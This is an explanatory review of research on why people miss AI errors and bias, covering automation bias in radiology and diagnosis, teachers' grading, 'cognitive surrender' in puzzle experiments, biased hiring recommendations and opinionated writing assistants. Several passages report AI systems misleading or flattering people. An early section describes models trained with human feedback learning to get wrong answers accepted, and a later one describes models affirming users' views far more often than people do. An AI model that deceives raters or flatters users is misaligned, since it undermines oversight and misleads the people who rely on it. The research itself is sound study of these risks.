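AI errors are usually more like the eye examination than the quotation, because they use the right vocabulary and sound like the surrounding text. But the researchers did not ask participants directly whether they had noticed anything out of place. A physician could have noticed the sentence about the pupils and left it out of her answer because it described a normal finding, whereas a quotation from a television series is more worth mentioning. The gap between 22% and 75% may therefore reflect what people thought worth reporting as well as what they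 noticed.

Even among the 43 physicians who reported either sentence, only one said they would contact the radiology department about it.

### Training AI for human approval

Training can unintentionally make errors harder to recognise. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training can reward both.

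In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge language models' answers to questions about long passages and to programming tasks, with only a few minutes for each answer. After the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs, although the models had not become better at the tasks.

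This result is now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and are several generations old, and developers now also train models on tasks where a program can verify the answer. That training should help with errors the program can detect, but less with misleading summaries or badly chosen citations. In a 2026 coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people still missed many defects in code that passed the obvious checks. The experiment did not compare models before and after training, so it can't show whether training for approval made such defects harder to find.

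### Looking at an edited image without detecting the edit

Researchers can separate looking at an error from recognising it more easily with images than with text. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026), 59 people viewed 60 photographs, most of which AI had altered, and judged whether each one was altered. The edits were either small (about 5% to 10% of the image) or large (25% to 40%), and either plausible or implausible. In one bedroom scene, the AI replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster, or the bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard. Webcams recorded roughly where people looked.

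People looked at the edit in 81% of the 1,704 trials with an altered image, but they correctly called the image altered in only 49%. They spent about 60% of their viewing time looking at the changed area when the edit was large, and about 16% when it was small. The plausibility of the edit had no detectable effect on where they looked, but the odds of a correct answer were about 2.2 times higher for implausible edits than for plausible ones. Edit size had a much smaller effect on accuracy, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

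Deng concludes that to catch an edit, people have to notice it and then judge it to be false, and that different features govern the two stages. Geometry partly explains the finding about attention, since people would look at a larger area more often even if their eyes moved at random.

Deng's term "look-but-fail-to-see errors", used for cases where people looked at an edit but did not call the image altered, is misleading for many of the plausible edits. If a dog on a bed is replaced with a cat, viewers can see the cat perfectly well but can't tell that it replaced a dog, because they don't have the original photograph. The cat is like the wrong dose in a fluent sentence, which readers can catch only by checking the source. A toaster in the dog's place is more like a contradiction, because it conflicts with the rest of the picture.

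The main analysis leaves out the unaltered photographs, so it does not show how often people wrongly called real scenes fake. Some of the effect of plausibility may come from people being more willing to answer "altered" whenever a picture looks odd, in which case they might also distrust a genuine photograph of a surfboard in a bedroom. Because everyone knew they were looking for altered images, the experiment did not test inattentional blindness.

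People may also need a separate look to search for errors. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, had 90 people watch five-second clips twice and judge whether the clips were real. People tended to look at whatever stood out visually, but less so during the second viewing, which the researchers interpret as a search for anomalies. If reading works similarly, a person who reads a draft once for its meaning may not yet have checked it for errors. But the experiment did not measure whether the second viewing improved people's judgements, and there seems to be little comparable eye-tracking research on people proofreading AI text.

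### Checking image descriptions without sight

Blind people increasingly use AI to describe photographs, labels and their surroundings, but they can't directly check for errors that a sighted person could find by glancing at the image. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) gives the example of a photograph taken on an aircraft. An accurate description says that the overhead bin has the labels 13F and 13D, while an inaccurate one mentions a seat labelled 12B. Both are fluent and specific, and a passenger could confidently follow either one to a seat.

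*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that some blind users also treat AI as more authoritative than it is, which makes undetected errors more likely. Another obstacle is that an AI's answer is sometimes explained with a heat map, which a blind user can't see.

Blind users have developed other ways to check. They compare a description with what they can hear, touch or smell, take another photograph from a different angle, or give the same image to several apps. When accuracy matters most, they often ask a sighted person. They also notice implausible details, such as an accordion in a kitchen, but this cannot catch a plausible error, such as reading 8 mg on a medicine label as 6 mg. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) cites earlier research in which blind people identified only about half of the errors made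 by software that names objects.

Chen and colleagues built a tool that makes it easier to compare answers. It uses three AI models to describe the same image three times each, then summarises where the nine descriptions agree and disagree. For example, a user might learn that some descriptions call a chair red and others pink. In a study, 15 blind or low-vision people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with this approach as with a single description. Fourteen of the 15 preferred seeing the variations.

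Comparing the descriptions lets the user detect an error without checking the image, but only if the descriptions disagree. Suppose each description has a 20% chance of misreading a label. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all nine descriptions are wrong is less than one in a million. But if glare on the photograph makes an 8 look like a 6 to every model, all nine may give the same wrong dose, and their agreement could make the user more confident in it. A new photograph without the glare would then be more useful than more descriptions of the old one.

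## Following wrong AI advice with the evidence in view

A user makes a commission error when she checks an AI's output against information that is enough to show it is wrong, but still follows it.

Users may follow wrong AI advice for several reasons, even with the evidence in view. The advice can anchor their judgement, because people who start from a suggested answer tend to adjust it too little. They may rely on the advice instead of working out their own answer, which leaves them nothing to compare with the AI's. Or they may reach their own answer but give it up because they think the AI is better informed.

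Giving up one's own answer for an AI's is often sensible. Suppose a user is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, they disagree on 230, and the AI is right on 190 of those. If the user always defers, her errors fall from 200 to 50. But she had answered 40 of those 50 questions correctly before she deferred, and by always deferring she catches none of the AI's errors. To do better than the AI, she has to distinguish some of those 40 questions from the 190 where the AI is right and she is wrong.

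### Telling deference from failing to notice

Users can give the same wrong answer as an AI for different reasons. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging residents, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. From that count alone, readers can't tell whether a resident would have made the same mistake without AI, overlooked the evidence, or saw the evidence and deferred to the AI.

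Researchers can identify the people who would have been wrong anyway by recording a judgement before showing the advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* did this with people interpreting X-rays. When the AI was right, its feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, so at least some people abandoned a correct answer. The losses might have been larger if the advice had appeared at the start, since people who have already committed to an answer may defend it.

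A person who changes her answer may also have seen something new. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked about this directly in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Ten radiology residents rated how suspicious mammograms looked on the BI-RADS scale, which ran from 1 to 5 in this study. Four weeks later they saw the same images with their own ratings and the AI's output, and could change their ratings.

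The residents changed 216 of 2,230 ratings. They said they made 37% of the changes because the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, and 32% because they trusted the AI over their own initial judgement. The other changes had different or unclear reasons. When the AI had found nothing, the residents lowered 67 ratings and raised 12. Overall, 131 changes brought the rating closer to the one two experts had agreed on, and 80 took it further away.

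The residents' reasons are evidence that both processes occur, but people do not always know why they changed their minds. The study also had no group that looked at the images again without AI, so some changes may have come from a second look.

Eye tracking can show whether people looked at the evidence, but not how they interpreted it. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it, and their fixation rate on those cases also fell. The lower rate does not show whether they overlooked the cancers or saw them and deferred to the AI. A recent experiment with teachers took another approach, making the evidence so obvious that hardly anyone could overlook it.

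### Wrong categories and false marks in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists gave BI-RADS ratings to 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

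| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm, because it compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than no advice. If they would have been right 60% of the time without advice, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and correct ones raised it by 20.

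Without AI, their accuracy could have been even lower. Before seeing any AI output, the residents in the study by Cîrlig and colleagues matched the experts' exact category in only 47% of ratings. Neighbouring categories are hard to tell apart, so a radiologist who accepts a suggested 3 where she would have chosen a 2 may not have had a firm view to begin with.

Dratsch and colleagues did not record the radiologists' judgements before showing them the AI's advice, or track their eyes, so the results cannot show whether the radiologists deferred to the AI or searched the images less well. According to RSNA, the researchers planned to use eye tracking next.

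*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the aneurysm study described earlier, comes closer. Its nine readers rated the same arteries with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, so the researchers knew how each reader rated a falsely marked spot when the mark was absent. False marks strongly affected the inexperienced readers but did not change how many spots the very experienced readers called clear. Moderately experienced readers called 18 of 30 spots clear without AI and 14 of 30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the increases in suspicion came at spots the same reader confidently called clear without AI.

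The false marks would have affected patients too, because inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false findings with AI, compared with 9 without it. But their readiness to believe the marks also helped them find every real aneurysm with AI, compared with 69% without it.

Experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. This may be because an expert can check a mark on an artery against the anatomy, whereas a suggested category gives only the AI's conclusion. However, this study had only three readers at each level of experience, and before the test all of them had seen five examples in which the AI was right.

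Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. They would have looked at the correct artery, recognised that the AI was wrong, and still ordered the scan. Better perception or knowledge of anatomy would not prevent this kind of error.

### Physicians who had studied AI's weaknesses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with conventional medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

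Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with altered ones.

These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. That is a large effect for physicians who had more than 12 minutes per case and did not have to use the AI.

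But every physician had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It also had no group without AI. Some physicians may have followed the AI because they could not diagnose the altered cases themselves.

### Teachers correcting an unfair mark

*Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which the evidence of a wrong mark was hard to overlook. 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with five answers, along with a list of which were right and which were wrong. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, the exercise had four right answers and deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh. The rest saw an exercise with only one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient.

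The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system. They then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

| Mark already given | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 instead of 8 (harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 instead of 2 (lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

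For harsh marks, the remaining unfairness was 22% larger under the AI label after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, and about 14% larger in the simple averages. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate's interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, the researchers report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two kinds of error.

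Under both labels, the unfairness that remained was larger than the difference between the labels. Counting the right answers would give the fair mark, while accepting the 5 would leave the mark 3 points off. Even when teachers thought a colleague had made the error, on average they left nearly half of it in place if it was harsh and almost two-thirds if it was lenient. This looks like anchoring on the 5, but no group marked the work without first seeing a mark, and some teachers may have disagreed with the fair mark itself, for example because they thought a 2 would discourage the student.

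The reason teachers deferred more to a harsh AI is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how able teachers thought the AI was. But the teachers rated its ability after giving their own marks, so they may have been justifying those marks. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, whether its marks were harsh or lenient, which fits poorly with the idea that they deferred to its competence. Perhaps teachers assume that a harsh mark from a machine follows strict rules that leave them less room for discretion.

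The effect was strongest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but the results don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology supervise it better.

### Cognitive surrender

People may also accept an AI's answer without forming one of their own. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender." They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They could catch the mistake by adding up the prices.

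In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. One group worked alone, while the other could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

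The second figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 31.5% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, about 14 percentage points fewer. The 31.5% includes puzzles they tried without consulting it. If the whole drop came from the 53% of puzzles on which they did consult it, roughly 27 in 100 consultations turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

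When the chatbot was right, people solved 71.0% of the puzzles. Averaging this with their accuracy when it was wrong gives about 51%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time would still have raised overall accuracy by about five points. This is possible because people often gave the same wrong answers without help. An AI that made less familiar mistakes could reduce accuracy more, unless people found those mistakes easier to spot.

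In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, participants consulted the chatbot slightly less often when they had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle than when they had no limit. They followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% with the limit, compared with 74.6% without). Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on the chatbot more.

Time pressure instead made it harder to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across all three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot rejected its answer and solved the puzzle themselves in 19.7% of cases, but in only 6.2% under time pressure. In another 13.8% of cases under time pressure, they rejected the answer and still got the puzzle wrong. In some of those cases, they may have run out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

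In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Each participant also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

| Measure | Neither incentives nor feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
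| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

People with incentives and feedback became more selective. They rejected wrong advice twice as often and followed correct advice slightly more often, but they still followed most of the wrong advice.

Participants with incentives and feedback were much better at solving puzzles alone, but a wrong chatbot still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with working alone. Without incentives and feedback, the drop was about 12 points. The difference between these drops may not be real, because accuracy without the chatbot was measured on only one puzzle per person. Still, there is no evidence here that incentives and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

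Shaw and Nave tested incentives and feedback only together, so either one could explain the improvement. Feedback could have worked by showing people that the chatbot was often wrong, which ordinary users rarely find out so quickly.

None of the three experiments recorded participants' answers before they opened the chatbot. Some participants may have solved the puzzle and then changed their answer, while others may have asked the chatbot immediately and copied its reply. "Cognitive surrender" fits the second group better. People who reported more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers, but the results do not show whether they thought about the puzzles first.

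### Rejecting correct advice

People can also give an AI too little weight. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion the opposite of automation bias.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but access to its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped on some cases and hurt on others. The radiologists gave them less weight than the AI's accuracy justified. They also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same X-ray.

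*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of diagnostic reasoning with a similar gap. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have rejected good suggestions, and others may never have asked the questions that would have produced them.

Under-reliance also appears in experiments better known for showing over-reliance. The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues gave the wrong category in about 20% of the cases where the AI's suggestion was correct. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment lost more by overriding good recommendations than they could have lost by trusting the AI completely.

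### How over-reliance and under-reliance can coexist

The mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues found can make the same person rely too much on an AI in one case and too little in the next. Let h be the odds of disease on the radiologist's own evidence, a the odds according to the AI, and w the weight she gives the AI, where 1 is full weight. If disease is as likely as not before anyone looks at the image, and she treats the two opinions as independent, she will conclude that the odds are

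h × a^w

Suppose the AI puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1 and has already accounted for everything the radiologist can see. The correct odds are then 4 to 1, whatever she thinks. If she gives the AI a weight of 0.75 and her own odds are 2 to 1 in favour, she concludes 5.7 to 1, which is too high because she has counted the same evidence twice. If her own odds are 2 to 1 against, she concludes 1.4 to 1, which is too low. So she relies on the AI too much when it agrees with her and too little when it disagrees.

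Signal detection theory also helps explain why both failures occur together. If accepting advice counts as a "yes", d′ measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, and c measures how reluctant they are to accept any. In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, people without incentives or feedback accepted 87.6% of correct advice and 80.0% of wrong advice. These rates give a d′ of only 0.3 and a c of −1.0, a strong leaning towards acceptance.

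Making such people more suspicious would lead them to reject more wrong advice, but also more correct advice. If they rejected half of the wrong advice while their d′ stayed at 0.3, they would also reject about 38% of the correct advice, up from 12%. With incentives and feedback, d′ rose to about 1.2 while c changed little. People rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, probably because more of them could solve the puzzles.

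This also helps explain why a person and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as classifying images, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content.

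Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging which advice to reject. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems in them were weaker than current ones. If AI now outperforms people at more of these tasks, more combinations may do worse than the AI alone, even when the person catches some of its errors.

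## Why bias in AI output is harder to notice than a mistake

The Greek teachers in the grading experiment could have caught the unfair mark by counting the right answers, but reviewers often have no such check for bias. An AI tool is biased if its output systematically favours or disfavours a group, an opinion or a product. Each output can look acceptable by itself, and the bias may exist only across many cases or in what the tool leaves out.

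An experiment on bias can measure whether people's decisions or opinions changed, whether they noticed that the tool was slanted, and whether they noticed a change in themselves. Accounts of this research often treat these outcomes as one, although someone can notice a slant and still follow it, or resist it without noticing it.

### A gap that one reviewer cannot see

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60% of the applicants from one group and 50% of equally qualified applicants from another. A recruiter who reviews 20 applicants from each group should expect 12 recommendations in the first group and 10 in the second, a gap of 2. But the gap varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

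√(20 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.1

Almost a third of recruiters in this position would see no gap at all, or a gap in the opposite direction. To show a gap reliably, a recruiter needs about this many applicants from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists.

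| Recommendation rates | Applicants needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 |
| 60% and 50% | about 385 |
| 70% and 50% | about 90 |
| 90% and 50% | about 17 |

A recruiter who sees 20 applicants from each group every week would need more than four months of records to show the 10-point gap. If five recruiters share the work, each sees only a fifth of the evidence. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so the recruiter would have to rule out those differences as the cause of the gap.

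Even then, she could not say which applicants the bias had harmed. An unbiased tool would also have rejected many of the same people, and there may be no single recommendation that she should have overruled.

Researchers can find bias in a résumé-screening tool by testing it on many résumés. A University of Washington audit of three language models found that they favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time when ranking résumés. The models never favoured Black male names over white male ones. A recruiter who sees each applicant once, under one name, cannot make these comparisons.

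AI output can also be biased by what it leaves out. A draft that gives four sound arguments for a policy and none against it may contain no false sentences. A clinician who suspects that an AI-written note leaves something out can check the recording of the consultation, but a reader has no comparable record of the arguments a balanced draft should contain.

Bias that comes from skewed training data can be hard to see. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, explain that a system trained on unrepresentative records tends to reproduce their imbalances. Suppose a developer trains software to recognise emotions from photographs in which nearly all the happy faces are white and nearly all the sad faces are Black. Every photograph may have the correct label, so a person who checks the labels one by one would find nothing wrong. But the software may learn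 to treat skin colour as a clue to emotion. It would then succeed on happy white people and sad Black people, and a user would see the problem only by testing it on sad white people or happy Black people.

Advertising in a chatbot's answers could be just as hard to spot. Suppose three brands of running shoe are equally good, and a chatbot without advertisers recommends each of them a third of the time. If one brand pays to be recommended half the time, every answer still recommends a good shoe. A user would have to ask the same question about 65 times to have an 80% chance of showing the bias, and most people ask once. A label would reveal the payment immediately, but people who know about a bias can still be influenced by it.

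### Biased hiring recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether human reviewers filter out racial bias in hiring recommendations. They had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to usher. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, indicated the candidates' race.

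The researchers excluded rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate. In the remaining rounds, participants had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often both white candidates were chosen.

Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three, they saw balanced, moderately biased and completely one-sided recommendations, in random order. To set the moderate bias, Wilson and colleagues had three real language models rank résumés and copied the models' average preference for white candidates. They reversed the direction of the bias for some participants.

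| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: people did | Low-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, towards the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| One-sided, towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
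| One-sided, towards the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI, people showed no clear racial preference. When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from them. When the recommendations were one-sided, people departed from them slightly more often but still mostly followed them. The paper's widely quoted figure of 90% applies only to one-sided recommendations for high-status jobs.

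These results show that people pass bias on, but not that they choose worse candidates because of it. The researchers had selected work histories of similar quality, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation and could reasonably use it to break a tie. But if thousands of ties were broken in the same direction, people would still be shut out of jobs because of their race.

Each participant also saw only one set of one-sided recommendations, so they had little chance to see a pattern. A tool that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose two from the same racial group one time in three, so a single set of two white names is weak evidence of bias.

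The main results don't show how many participants noticed the bias. The researchers asked about the quality and importance of the recommendations, which doesn't measure whether participants saw them as biased. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them to a large extent. For high-status jobs, one-sided recommendations against white candidates made these participants about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than without AI.

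Some participants resisted bias that matched common stereotypes. When one-sided recommendations favored white candidates for high-status jobs and the other candidates for low-status ones, people who called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by only about 4 points. When the recommendations went against the stereotypes, the same people's choices shifted by about 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias is more obvious when it follows a familiar stereotype. That is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and people rated the importance of the recommendations after making their choices.

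In an earlier hiring experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave 260 people recommendations that favoured either German or Turkish candidates. People relied on the recommendations less when they noticed the bias. Noticing the bias may have made people resist the recommendations, but people who were already sceptical may also have been more likely to notice it.

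Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. In half of the design, participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés. The test, which some employers use in bias training, measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures of high or low status. Taking it first was associated with selecting candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant. The overall effect did not clearly depend on what the AI recommended, so the test may have changed how people chose in general without making them better at resisting a biased tool. Test scores did not predict people's choices.

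### Writing assistants with a slant

A slanted writing assistant can affect what users themselves say and believe, while a biased recommendation affects a decision about someone else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour one side, and it suggested ways to continue their text.

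People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good for society. An assistant with the opposite slant had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains part of this, because the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But it was about half as large among people who took four to six minutes. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

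Their opinions shifted too, though less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without an assistant.

People were less likely to notice the assistant's slant when they agreed with it. Only 10% of those who agreed denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who disagreed. An argument for our own side may look like a fair description, so we are less likely to recognize it as an argument. Flattery could be hard to notice for the same reason. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) describes tests in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Users often called the more flattering models "objective" or "fair".

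The 10% and 30% figures are only rough measures of noticing. Someone could find suggestions reasonable and still see that they were unbalanced, but the question did not allow for that answer. No group used an unslanted assistant, so we also don't know how many people would have called neutral suggestions unbalanced. Nartker and colleagues found the same gap in research on inattentional blindness, where experimenters had rarely asked people about an object that wasn't there.

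Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

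People who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole shift. Even the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words shifted. This result is harder to interpret because people chose whether to accept suggestions, but it suggests that the influence does not come only from pasting in the AI's text.

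About three-quarters of the people given AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. One suggestion continued a sentence about the death penalty by arguing that it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Because that is a common argument, readers are unlikely to see it as a mistake, and they could recognise the slant only by noticing that the suggestions kept favouring the same side.

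### Whether a warning reduces the influence

If people are influenced because they do not notice the slant, telling them about it should help. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, with 1,097 people and GPT-4. They recorded participants' opinions, and weeks later each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some learned before writing that the AI was biased, and others learned it immediately afterwards.

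The opinions of people who used the AI moved towards its side, but those of the control group did not. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

This is a null result, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit. But they had expected warnings to help, partly because similar ones had worked against misinformation. In a 1997 experiment with a similar result, Fogg and Nass told some people that a computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they had played a guessing game. According to Requarth, these people still rated their own performance higher than people given neutral feedback did.

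One possible reason is that a warning identifies a slant without showing people how far it has shifted their views. To correct for that shift, a writer would have to know what she would have thought without the suggestions, and she has no record of that. Warnings may be easier to use when people can check each piece of advice against evidence. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduced the bias people picked up in a simulated diagnosis task where they could make such checks.

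The cause of the shift is also uncertain. People may change their opinion to fit what they have written, or infer their opinion from it. Or the suggestions may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to separate these explanations. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so people may have later returned to their earlier opinions.

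### Noticing a change in oneself

In the 2023 experiment, 34% of people whose views matched the assistant's slant said it had inspired or changed their argument. About 20% of those who disagreed with it said the same, although they were the most likely to notice the slant. People whose views matched also accepted more suggestions, so they may have been reporting how much text they took rather than how far their opinion moved.

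Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of the assistant's influence on their opinions, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The share of people who called social media good for society rose by 10 percentage points with the assistant that favoured social media. As few as one person in ten may have given a different answer because of the assistant, so many of those who denied being influenced could have been right.

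The 2026 experiments provide stronger evidence, with an average shift of nearly half a point. If everyone who shifted had moved by one point, almost half of the participants would have shifted. Yet most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. Some of them were probably wrong, but the averages don't show which ones. Comparing a person's answer with their earlier one is also an imperfect way to tell, because answers vary from week to week even without AI.

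Expertise may not help people notice when something has biased their judgement. Requarth, who writes about AI in science, describes a study in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The agents' valuations followed the asking prices as closely as the students' did. But the students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly attributed their valuations to the property and their own judgement.

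Requarth distinguishes rejecting a bad suggestion from noticing that one's view of the problem has shifted. A neuroscientist who asks a chatbot to criticise a grant proposal may reject every change it suggests and still spend the afternoon on the weakness it raised first. Because she remembers rejecting each change, she could conclude that the chatbot had no influence on her. Requarth points out that nobody has yet followed scientists over time to see whether this happens, so the worry is plausible but unconfirmed.

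### Bias that outlasts the AI

A person who adopts a tool's bias may keep it when working without the tool. Vicente and Matute tested this with an invented disease. Participants diagnosed patients by judging whether images made of 2,500 cells had more dark or light ones. A simulated AI labelled each image as positive or negative. In the first two experiments, it was right on 50 of 60 images but always wrong on those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

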